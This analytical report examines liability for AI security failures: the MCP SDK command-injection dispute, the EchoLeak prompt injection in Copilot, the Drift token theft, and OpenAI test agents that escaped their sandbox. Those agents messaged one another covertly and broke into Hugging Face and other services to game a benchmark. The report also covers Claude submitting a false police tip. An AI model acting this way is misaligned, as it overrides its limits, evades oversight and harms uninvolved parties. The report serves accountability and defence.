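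OX proposed that applications run only commands from a list fixed in advance, or that the SDK allow only approved programs. It also suggested that the SDK run arbitrary commands only if the developer sets a flag whose name makes the danger plain. OX argues that one such change would protect every product built on the SDK, whereas thousands of developers, most of them not security specialists, will never all check their inputs correctly.

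Good evidence supports the second half of that argument. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had seen the danger and restricted which programs could run, but OX got past the restriction in one step. Even well-funded teams make the same mistakes as each other. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a different weakness, which lets an outsider make a server send requests to other machines. According to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, Google, JPMorgan, France's digital agency and an Indonesian city all had to fix it in their own MCP servers.

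According to VentureBeat, the case for Anthropic is that STDIO exists to launch local programs, and that anyone who can edit the configuration file already has permission to run commands on that machine. On this view, restricting what the SDK may launch would either break the feature or move the attack into the launched program. A software developer who commented on the Tom's Hardware article made the same point about directories of MCP servers, where an attacker who supplies both the launch command and the program can hide the malicious code in the program.

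Whether a change to the SDK would help depends on how the attacker gets in. The table assumes that the SDK blocks arbitrary commands unless the developer sets OX's flag.

| Way in | Example | Would the flag have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A settings page lets users enter a launch command | LangFlow, LiteLLM | Partly. The developer would have had to allow it knowingly |
| The page offers no such option, but the server still accepts one | Letta, DocsGPT | Probably. The makers had no reason to set the flag |
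| Hidden text makes a coding assistant edit its own configuration | Windsurf | Hardly. The tool has to launch whatever servers its user adds |
| Someone publishes a malicious server in a directory | Nine of the 11 directories that OX tested | No. The program itself is malicious |

OX therefore overstates what one change could do. Its own tests also weaken its proposal for a list of approved programs in the SDK, because that list could fail just as Flowise's did. And no change to an SDK protects a product until its maker installs the new version.

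But the argument for leaving the SDK alone doesn't work against the flag, because developers could still launch anything they wanted. They would only have to state in their code that they meant to, which would give reviewers something to search for. A better objection is that many developers would set the flag without thinking, to make an error message go away. This is more likely if, as OX itself worries, AI coding assistants rarely question the libraries they use. Even so, Anthropic should have accepted the flag, because most products would need no changes, the others would need one line of code, and it would probably have protected companies like Letta.

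Directories need a different fix, a security review before they publish a server, and at least one already has it. OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 directories, and nine published it without a review. GitHub's registry rejected it.

### What the maintainers have changed since

The maintainers knew before OX's disclosure that local servers could be dangerous. In an earlier proposal, the Model Context Protocol project acknowledged that the specification didn't cover client applications that install a local server in one click and run its command without showing it to the user. The proposal placed the new requirements on the makers of those applications. The project also had guidance for developers and server operators in its *Security Best Practices* (2025).

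The Model Context Protocol project's written position has since become clearer. Its security policy explains that starting a malicious local server already lets it run any code. The policy warns that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox" and makes whoever runs a local server with reduced privileges responsible for enforcing that limit. This is much more useful to a developer than advice to be careful because it identifies a specific protection that the SDK lacks.

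The behaviour seems not to have changed. In May, VentureBeat found no architectural change, and Forkast reported that the design was still the same as a new version of the specification approached release. That version, the largest revision since MCP's launch, came out on 28 July. Its main improvements are for remote connections, including a standard method of authorisation. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems on MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves even more of the enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run. A new deprecation policy keeps the revision's changes in place until at least mid-2027.

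The project's Security Interest Group, which anyone can join, now covers the unresolved questions. According to the project, these include how an application can verify the local programs it starts, how to isolate them, and which security defaults the SDKs should share. The group assesses proposals and passes them to the teams that own the relevant part of the protocol, so it can bring them a safer default but can't introduce one itself. Anthropic, which OX wanted to persuade, no longer governs the protocol alone, so a buyer who wants the default changed now has to convince a community of maintainers.

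### What a written warning can do

A written warning has some practical value, and under the negligence rule from the earlier example, it helps establish what care a developer should have taken. But a warning to use something "with caution" gives the developer no specific steps, and Flowise was cautious and still failed. OX more specifically advises developers to block user input from reaching the launch command, or let it select only from commands they have set up, and to run MCP services in a sandbox.

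Warnings also reach only the people who read them, unlike defaults, which apply to everyone who uses the code. This matters more when more companies stand between the hazard and the buyer. GPT Researcher relied on LangChain's adapter, which relied on Anthropic's SDK. LangChain and Anthropic both called the behaviour expected, and OX's table listed no patch for GPT Researcher. Upsonic, another agent toolkit, responded to its CVE by adding a warning for its users. The buyer of a finished product at the end of such a chain may never learn that the product launches local programs.

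Buyers can't easily check for themselves whether an MCP server is safe. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) ran existing security scanners on 64,611 unique MCP servers. The scanners rated 96.89% as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were correct, and different scanners often disagreed. OX advises buyers to prefer components with commercial backing and to treat an open-source project as high-risk if it takes more than 30 days to respond to a critical report. However, LangFlow, which IBM backs, took more than twice that long to respond.

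Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported in November that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of further vulnerabilities in software built on MCP. The makers had fixed the five that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had disclosed privately remained unfixed. A buyer can't wait for all of these repairs, but it can ask each supplier whether the product launches local programs and who can change the launch command, and run the product in a sandbox that can't reach the pay file.

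## Two breaches of workplace AI tools: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesloft Drift

Many workplace AI tools run on the supplier's computers, so the buyer cannot put them in a sandbox and controls little more than their settings. Two of these tools had serious security failures in 2025. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, researchers found a flaw that let an outsider steal data by sending an email. Microsoft fixed it before any known attack. At Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, a thief stole the access tokens that the company's AI chat agent, Drift, held for its customers, and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies.

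### The Copilot flaw

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches for relevant emails and files and passes them to a language model with the question. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could email an employee a carefully worded message that Copilot would follow as instructions and send private data out of the company. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything or ask about the email. Like the payroll theft, it is a prompt injection, but it is easier to attempt because the attacker needs only an email address, not permission to edit a wiki.

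According to Aim Labs' report on the flaw, *EchoLeak*, anything Copilot had gathered for the conversation could leak, including the chat history, the documents it had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot can open only what the employee can open, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out, so an attacker's email to the finance director would have put far more at risk than one to a new intern.

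According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a scholarly case study of the flaw, the attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and two safeguards against data leaving the company. The developer Simon Willison had already seen similar thefts in a dozen products. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), Willison blames the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads a company's email has the first two by design, so its maker has to block the third.

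Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", on the standard scale for software vulnerabilities, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or "high". GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue, lists both scores. Both scores reflect judgements that the attack was easy, needed no account and could expose a great deal of information. Microsoft's score is higher because the company judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker might also alter some data.

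Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the repair in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public learned of it on 11 June. Because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, it could repair the flaw without waiting for thousands of developers to install an update, as a change to the MCP kits would require. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users had nothing more to do, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports.

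### What Copilot's buyers could have done

Buyers could not have repaired the flaw, but they could have reduced their exposure. Aim Labs thinks most organisations were at risk because of Copilot's default configuration, and it mentions two settings that could have helped. One told Copilot to ignore emails from outside the organisation. The other used data loss prevention tags, which mark sensitive material so that software can restrict its use.

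If Copilot had ignored outside email, this route would have been closed, but Copilot would have been much less useful to anyone who deals with customers or suppliers. Tags would have left the route open and protected only the files that someone had remembered to label. David C's rule on privileges would be a better fix, since Copilot would have no access to the finance director's files while it read a stranger's email, but only Microsoft could build that into the product.

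Buyers also had no particular reason to change either setting, because they didn't know about the flaw. Microsoft's silence during the repair was defensible, since a warning in January would have shown attackers where to look. But its customers ran a serious risk for about four months without choosing to. They also have to take Microsoft's word that nobody lost data, because an attack would have looked to them like Copilot working normally, and Microsoft had the best view of the service.

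| Party | Could it prevent a theft? | Could it detect one? | Whom did it tell, and when? | What did it bear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, by changing Copilot | It was best placed to, as it ran the service | The public, on 11 June 2025, after the repair | The cost of the repair |
| Aim Labs | No | It found the flaw but couldn't see attacks on others | Microsoft, in January 2025, and the public, on 11 June | The cost of the research, which also promotes its own protective software |
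| Buyers | Partly, by excluding outside email or tagging sensitive files | Hardly | Nobody, as they learned of it last | Months of unknown risk, but no known loss |

Microsoft has since handled similar flaws in the same way. In a 2026 notice about another command injection in Copilot, CVE-2026-42824, Microsoft told users that it had already dealt with the problem and was publishing only for transparency. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, Microsoft's notice about a further flaw, CVE-2026-26129, uses the same words. A buyer can't act on any one of these notices, but several of them together are a reason to reconsider how much Copilot should be able to read.

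### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It is more useful if it can reach their sales records, which many keep with Salesforce, a large supplier of customer-management software. To allow this, a company gives Drift a token through OAuth, a standard that lets one program access another without a password. The thief who stole these tokens could use them to reach the records without tricking the chatbot.

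The dates in the table come mainly from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an account by Google's threat researchers and its incident-response firm Mandiant, and from Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The company posted its notices there, along with a summary of the investigation it hired Mandiant to carry out.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
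|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder gets into the GitHub account where Salesloft keeps its code, copies some of it and adds a guest user |
| After that | The intruder enters Drift's cloud environment at Amazon and takes customers' tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder uses the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The intruder also reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
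| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 26 August | Google publishes a warning |
| 28 August | Google finds that the theft went beyond Salesforce and tells customers to treat every Drift token as compromised |
| 5 to 16 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 30 September | Mandiant finishes its investigation |

Google's researchers concluded that the thief mainly wanted credentials. The thief searched the copied data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service, which could enable further thefts. The researchers found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Mandiant confirmed that Drift was technically separate from Salesloft's main product and found only limited reconnaissance in the main product. Salesloft's summary doesn't explain how the intruder first got into the GitHub account.

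Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). That figure counts organisations that were exposed, whether or not they lost data. By the time CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* appeared a month later, nearly 40 companies had said publicly that the attack affected them, and more than 20 of them sold security products.

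Salesloft's early notices were too reassuring. The company told customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce, and Google corrected this eight days after the first revocation. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that the theft had affected it, but it investigated anyway and found that one email account was exposed through Drift's email connection.

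### Why some customers lost nothing

The internet company Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by a victim. The thief first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August the thief copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no sign that its data was affected until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August. Cloudflare told its customers on 2 September.

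Some of those customers had pasted passwords or keys into their support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. "We are responsible for the tools that we select", it wrote, and "we own the consequences" when attackers compromise them.

Zscaler, a security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The thief used it in the meantime. Zscaler lost customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. Its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire "and probably hundreds, if not thousands of others". Suppliers describe their own security in these questionnaires, and this one evidently didn't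 reveal the weakness that led to the breach.

Okta, which sells login and identity software, also used Drift, and the thief tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempts failed because the company had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta noticed the attempts only when it checked its logs after hearing of the theft, so the setting protected it without anyone having to spot the attack. Okta has a commercial interest in telling this story because it sells related protections, but Zscaler drew the same lesson about limiting addresses, and Cloudflare now recommends such limits to everyone.

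Other buyers were safer because Drift could reach less. Sophos (2025) used the chatbot without connecting it directly to Salesforce. Secureworks, which Sophos owns, had shut down its Drift account and all its connections in April. If Zscaler had removed its token the day it stopped using Drift, the thief could not have used it.

Only the vendors could fix the causes of either failure, but Drift's customers had a much better way to limit the loss than Copilot's did. Drift's servers connected from known IP addresses and the thief did not, so Okta could block the thief and keep using the chatbot. Copilot buyers could not separate the attack from normal use in this way, because a malicious email arrives like any other and Copilot itself would have leaked the data using its normal permissions. Okta's protection took staff time, whereas a Copilot buyer would have had to give up part of the product.

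Setting address limits takes considerable staff time, however. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that it can take "days and weeks" of testing and needs help from every supplier involved. If 700 customers each spent two days on it, that would be about six years of work for one person. Many suppliers of online software don't offer the setting. Under a negligence rule, a court would have to decide whether a careful buyer would have used it in August 2025. The number of security companies among the victims suggests that it was far from standard practice, even though Salesforce offered it and, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Drift's addresses were available in advance.

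| Party | Could it prevent the theft? | Could it detect it? | Whom did it tell, and when? | What did it bear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | Yes, by protecting its code and its customers' tokens | Yes, but it missed the intruder for months | Customers, from 20 August, at first too narrowly | The investigation, 11 days with Drift offline, and a lawsuit |
| Salesforce | Partly, by requiring address limits for connected apps | Yes, from the unfamiliar addresses | Affected customers, after the theft | Its own response and an extortion threat |
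| Google | Only for its own email service | Yes, though it confirmed the email theft 19 days later | The public, on 26 August, and affected email administrators after 28 August | Its own response |
| Buyers | Partly, by limiting addresses and deleting unused tokens | Yes, from their Salesforce logs | Their own customers, on 2 September in Cloudflare's case | Investigations, new credentials and lost trust |
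| Buyers' customers | Only by keeping secrets out of support requests | No | Nobody | Exposed data and the work of replacing keys |

The breach also affected companies that didn't use Drift. As a precaution, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product as well, although there was no sign of malicious activity there. Until Salesloft restored the link in September, sales teams couldn't import Salesforce records, and their forecasts were out of date or unavailable.

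### Lawsuits and new rules

In October 2025, a hacking group threatened to publish data stolen through Drift. Salesforce told customers that it wouldn't pay, according to Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won't Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025). The same month, Caulder's *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reported a proposed class action in Georgia on behalf of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with property businesses that used AppFolio's software. The suit alleges that the August breach exposed their personal information. They were three steps away from Salesloft in the supply chain and had no say in whether anyone used Drift.

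The Drift cases are easy to confuse with a larger group of lawsuits over data stolen from Salesforce accounts. Plaintiffs in that group allege that attackers tricked Salesforce customers such as Allianz Life and TransUnion into giving them access. In its *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025), the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation refused to combine the cases against all these companies because each breach had its own facts. The panel added that most of the complaints didn't mention Salesforce. A judge in Northern California later consolidated 13 class actions filed there, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). On 22 May 2026, Salesforce asked the court to dismiss the consolidated complaint, and the Northern District of California's docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident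 Litigation* lists a hearing for 29 October.

Salesloft changed its own practices while Drift was offline. It replaced credentials, improved its logging, shortened login sessions on internal systems and cut staff privileges to the minimum. With Mandiant's help it also stopped using personal access tokens for its code. These repairs helped its existing customers, but another supplier could still have its tokens stolen in the same way. This happened in October 2025, when attackers obtained tokens for more than 200 organisations from Gainsight, whose software also connects to Salesforce. Okta was a Gainsight customer too, and its controls again kept the attackers out.

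Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* required every supplier that connects to its platform to adopt four controls by 11 May 2026. One limits the IP addresses from which an app can renew its access. Another replaces the renewal token each time the app uses it, so that a stolen copy soon stops working. Tokens left unused for 30 days expire. Suppliers can't switch the controls off once they have confirmed them, and they must report security incidents to Salesforce immediately. Those that don't comply risk losing their place in Salesforce's app marketplace or their connection to its services.

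This moves much of Okta's precaution from the buyer to the builder. An app's supplier knows which addresses the app uses, so it can enter them once and protect all its customers, including those who don't know about the setting. This still takes time, and Docusign (2026), which makes document-signing software, was still rolling out the controls in August 2026, three months after the deadline.

In a separate change, Salesforce has given buyers more control over which apps can connect. Since September 2025, it has blocked most users from newly connecting apps that an administrator hasn't installed (*Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions*, 2025). This change wouldn't have stopped the Drift theft, because apps that a company had already installed kept working.

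Even the new address limits have gaps. They apply when an app renews its access, so a thief could still use a stolen access token until it expired. They also would not stop an attacker who sent requests from a supplier's approved addresses, and the Drift intruder had been inside Drift's own cloud environment. Against such an attacker, a buyer would have to rely on having given the app access to little data.

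## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: harm to parties with no contract

A chain of business dealings connected the people in the AppFolio suit to Salesloft. Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets, had no such connection to the AI agents that harmed it in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the agents on its own research systems when they got out and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face hadn't bought the agents or agreed to the test.

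### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. During training in May and June, many of the agents running on OpenAI's research models were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways around both limits and left one another messages in a shared software store. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a resulting outage in early July didn't know about the messages. They repaired the damage and the tests resumed.

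The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Stuck agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July they got into Hugging Face's platform, first with login credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet and then through previously unknown flaws. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one and took a limited amount of private data. Many already had the answers they needed but believed that the grader also checked how they had found them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

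Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with the public models. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and it announced its involvement two days later. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials found in its investigation.

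Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and The Record reports that the safety filters of leading AI models blocked part of this work. Hugging Face used open-source models instead. The agents that attacked it ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full capabilities.

### How long the others waited

The same agents also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud platform Modal. Modal blamed a flaw in the customer's code and said its own infrastructure was safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

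OpenAI found other cases while searching about 50 petabytes of records. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026). OpenAI sends a notice if a model got around security controls without permission or disrupted someone's service, so a notice doesn't mean that private data leaked. Four of the recipients were Australian government bodies. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

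Outside researchers traced an attack on RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language, to OpenAI's agents. The agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages in May, and the maintainers closed sign-ups for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the platform but described their tasks as benign. The researchers reported that OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems about the attack, as Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Willison reasons that the company either still couldn't find the attack in its own logs or knew and kept quiet.

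Anthropic has had similar trouble on a smaller scale. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

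While working through example tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police tip form to say that it remembered seeing someone who matched a description near the scene of an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

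| Affected party | When the agents acted (2026) | When the builder found out | When the builder told the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 to 20 July | By 21 July |
| Four Australian government bodies | June | Mid-August | 10 to 24 September |
| RubyGems | 5 to 12 May | By September | Not before September, according to the researchers |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October |

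Hugging Face and RubyGems both noticed the attacks on them, but neither could tell whose agents were responsible. The Australian bodies waited about four to six weeks for notice after OpenAI found the activity. Unlike an outside party, a buyer can write a notification deadline into its contract. On the day of Anthropic's report, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

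### What a stranger can claim

Hugging Face had only the first of the three kinds of control in Singapore's 2025 paper. It could enforce limits on its own servers, but it couldn't delegate any duty to OpenAI or verify that OpenAI's test was secure. It also got nothing in return for the risk, whereas a buyer might ask for a lower price.

Neither Hugging Face nor Australia had a contract that set an amount of compensation, so redress has depended largely on goodwill. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for details of the attack to be released, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI has offered Australia credits from a $1 billion fund.

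A stranger who wants more has to rely on general law, and the hacking statutes fit badly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and anyone who loses at least $5,000 can sue. But it is hard to accuse a company of intent if it didn't know what its agent was doing, as the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. One of OpenAI's agents wrote during the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized". If a human employee had written that, it would be strong evidence. But American agency law treats a program as its user's instrument. The company can't blame the program, but it is far from clear that a court would count the program's reasoning as the company's own knowledge.

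Negligence fits better because it depends on what care the company took, and OpenAI's own account supplies much of the evidence. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of misconduct but wasn't running it on these tests. It found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

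OpenAI can argue that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws no one knew about. It also had a good reason to switch off the filters that make a model refuse, since testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. But monitoring wouldn't have spoiled the measurement, and the warning signs in late May make the lack of monitoring harder to excuse.

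### The suit against OpenAI

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), was the first to sue OpenAI over the break-in. It filed in San Francisco Superior Court under California's anti-hacking law and Unfair Competition Law. LASST alleges that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards and then supervised the agents poorly, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. It wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission and requiring the company to change its development practices.

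LASST's main difficulty is that the agents didn't break into its computers. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to educate regulators and the public about the incident. Hugging Face would have a more direct claim, but it isn't a party to the suit, and Delangue has publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

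OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". In its defence, it cites the technical report it published, its slower pace of development and a model it held back for not meeting its safety standards, according to Dickinson Wright. These steps all came after the break-in. They may persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary, but they have little bearing on whether the access in July was lawful. OpenAI was still fighting the suit in early November.

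That month, a larger group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they argue partly that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't require a contract. They are asking for far more than LASST is, and a court may well be reluctant to impose such a broad ban on the basis of public nuisance.

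### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Congress could remove the problem of intent by changing the hacking law. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

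OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. It knew its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it, so a case under the developer rule would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill probably wouldn't cover Claude's false tip to the police, because nobody's computer was hacked.

Murphy spoke of "prison time" for the heads of big AI companies, and Hawley wants higher criminal penalties than the law now allows. MeriTalk gives no maximum sentence or fine. The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November. Hawley had previewed it at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, which ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). His position conflicts with that of much of the Republican party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators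 debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). The administration has preferred a "morally binding" safety pledge, which Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed as unenforceable.

Hawley's speeches go further than the bill. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wants to apply the principle "If you break it, you pay for it" to AI companies. Under that principle, even a careful builder would pay for the harm it caused, whereas the bill would leave that loss with the stranger.

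### Builder, operator or both

The case for making producers pay applies here too, because the builder trains the model and can discover what it is capable of. A travel agency that uses a ready-made agent to book flights is unlikely to foresee that the agent might break into a server.

But operators choose the task, grant the access and can watch what happens. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing OpenAI's models when it noticed unusual data transfers from its tests. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within about an hour. If only builders had to pay for harm, operators would have less reason to watch closely.

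The bill is right to cover both developers and operators, and to ask more of developers. An outside party often can't tell which of them was at fault, and it never agreed to any contract in which they shifted the blame. Where one company is both developer and operator, as OpenAI was, there is a good case for going further and making it pay for the damage regardless of fault. Only OpenAI and the outside parties could have made the test safer. Hugging Face and its users did have weaknesses to fix, but human attackers already give them enough reason to fix them. A more serious objection is that laboratories might run fewer tests of dangerous abilities, and the public needs those tests. But monitoring the tests properly seems a better way for laboratories to avoid paying damages than giving them up.

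Many news reports called these agents "rogue", which can make it sound as if no company was responsible. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, that the word obscures the difference between autonomy and a faulty reward on a task that people set. Khlaaf is right about responsibility, because people at OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the level of supervision. But the word does describe something real about the agents' behaviour, since no one told them to attack Hugging Face, and a few refused to join in once they saw what the others were doing.

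Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the senators that agents now work so fast, and in such numbers, that detailed human supervision is often impossible. This makes it harder to prove that a particular person was careless, which is another reason to hold the company liable. It also means that the company's logs may be the only evidence of whose agents did the damage. A company that expects to pay for damage revealed in its logs has a reason not to check them, or not to report what it finds, so any liability rule needs a separate and heavier penalty for failing to report.

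## Five frameworks for dividing responsibility

Companies that buy AI from one another can agree on who will do what, a chance Hugging Face and OpenAI did not have, and several organisations have published frameworks to help them. Two come from industry groups, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and the Cloud Security Alliance. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, have each published their own guidance. A company that divides the work between itself and its customers has an interest in the result. Sellers also helped write CoSAI's framework, whose contributors included Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, according to CoSAI's announcement (2026).

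Vellante and Case's SiliconANGLE analysis distinguishes "responsible", "accountable" and "liable", which people often use interchangeably. The responsible party performs a task, the accountable party answers for the result, and the liable party bears the cost. In the payroll case, the application developer might be responsible for building an approval step for outgoing email, while the buyer is accountable for whether the chatbot has one. The contract could still leave the whole loss with the employees whose pay details leaked.

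### Five layers and one accountable party

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the coalition's governing board approved on 26 May, is the most detailed of the five. Earlier shared-responsibility models for AI had three layers, covering the platform, the application and usage. CoSAI added layers for information and the model provider, and widened the usage layer to include industry-specific laws.

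| Layer | What it covers | In the HR chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Laws, company policy, staff training | The rules on what staff can use the chatbot for |
| AI Information | Data, access to it, AI tools that staff use without permission | The wiki and the pay file |
| AI Application | The product, its connections and its safeguards | The system prompt and the email tool |
| AI Platform | The machines and services that run the model | The cloud service behind the chatbot |
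| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | The language model |

Each layer contains several components. CoSAI's main rule is that "there should be exactly one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps", though other parties can do the work or support it. For identity and access management, for example, the buyer is accountable, the cloud platform is responsible, and the application developer supports both. For an application's connections to data, the developer is accountable and the buyer is responsible.

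CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning even when an application developer does it. The provider can't sensibly be accountable for training data it has never seen. NTIA treats a company that fine-tunes a model as a developer itself, which makes more sense. CoSAI does count anyone who substantially modifies a model for distribution as a model provider, but that leaves out a company that fine-tunes a model for its own staff.

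CoSAI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection that extracts personal data from a customer-service chatbot. The model provider is responsible for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate, and the application developer for checking inputs and limiting what the chatbot can access. The buyer is responsible for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot can use, and having an incident plan. The coalition wants people to ask which controls failed and who repairs each one, instead of whose fault the breach was.

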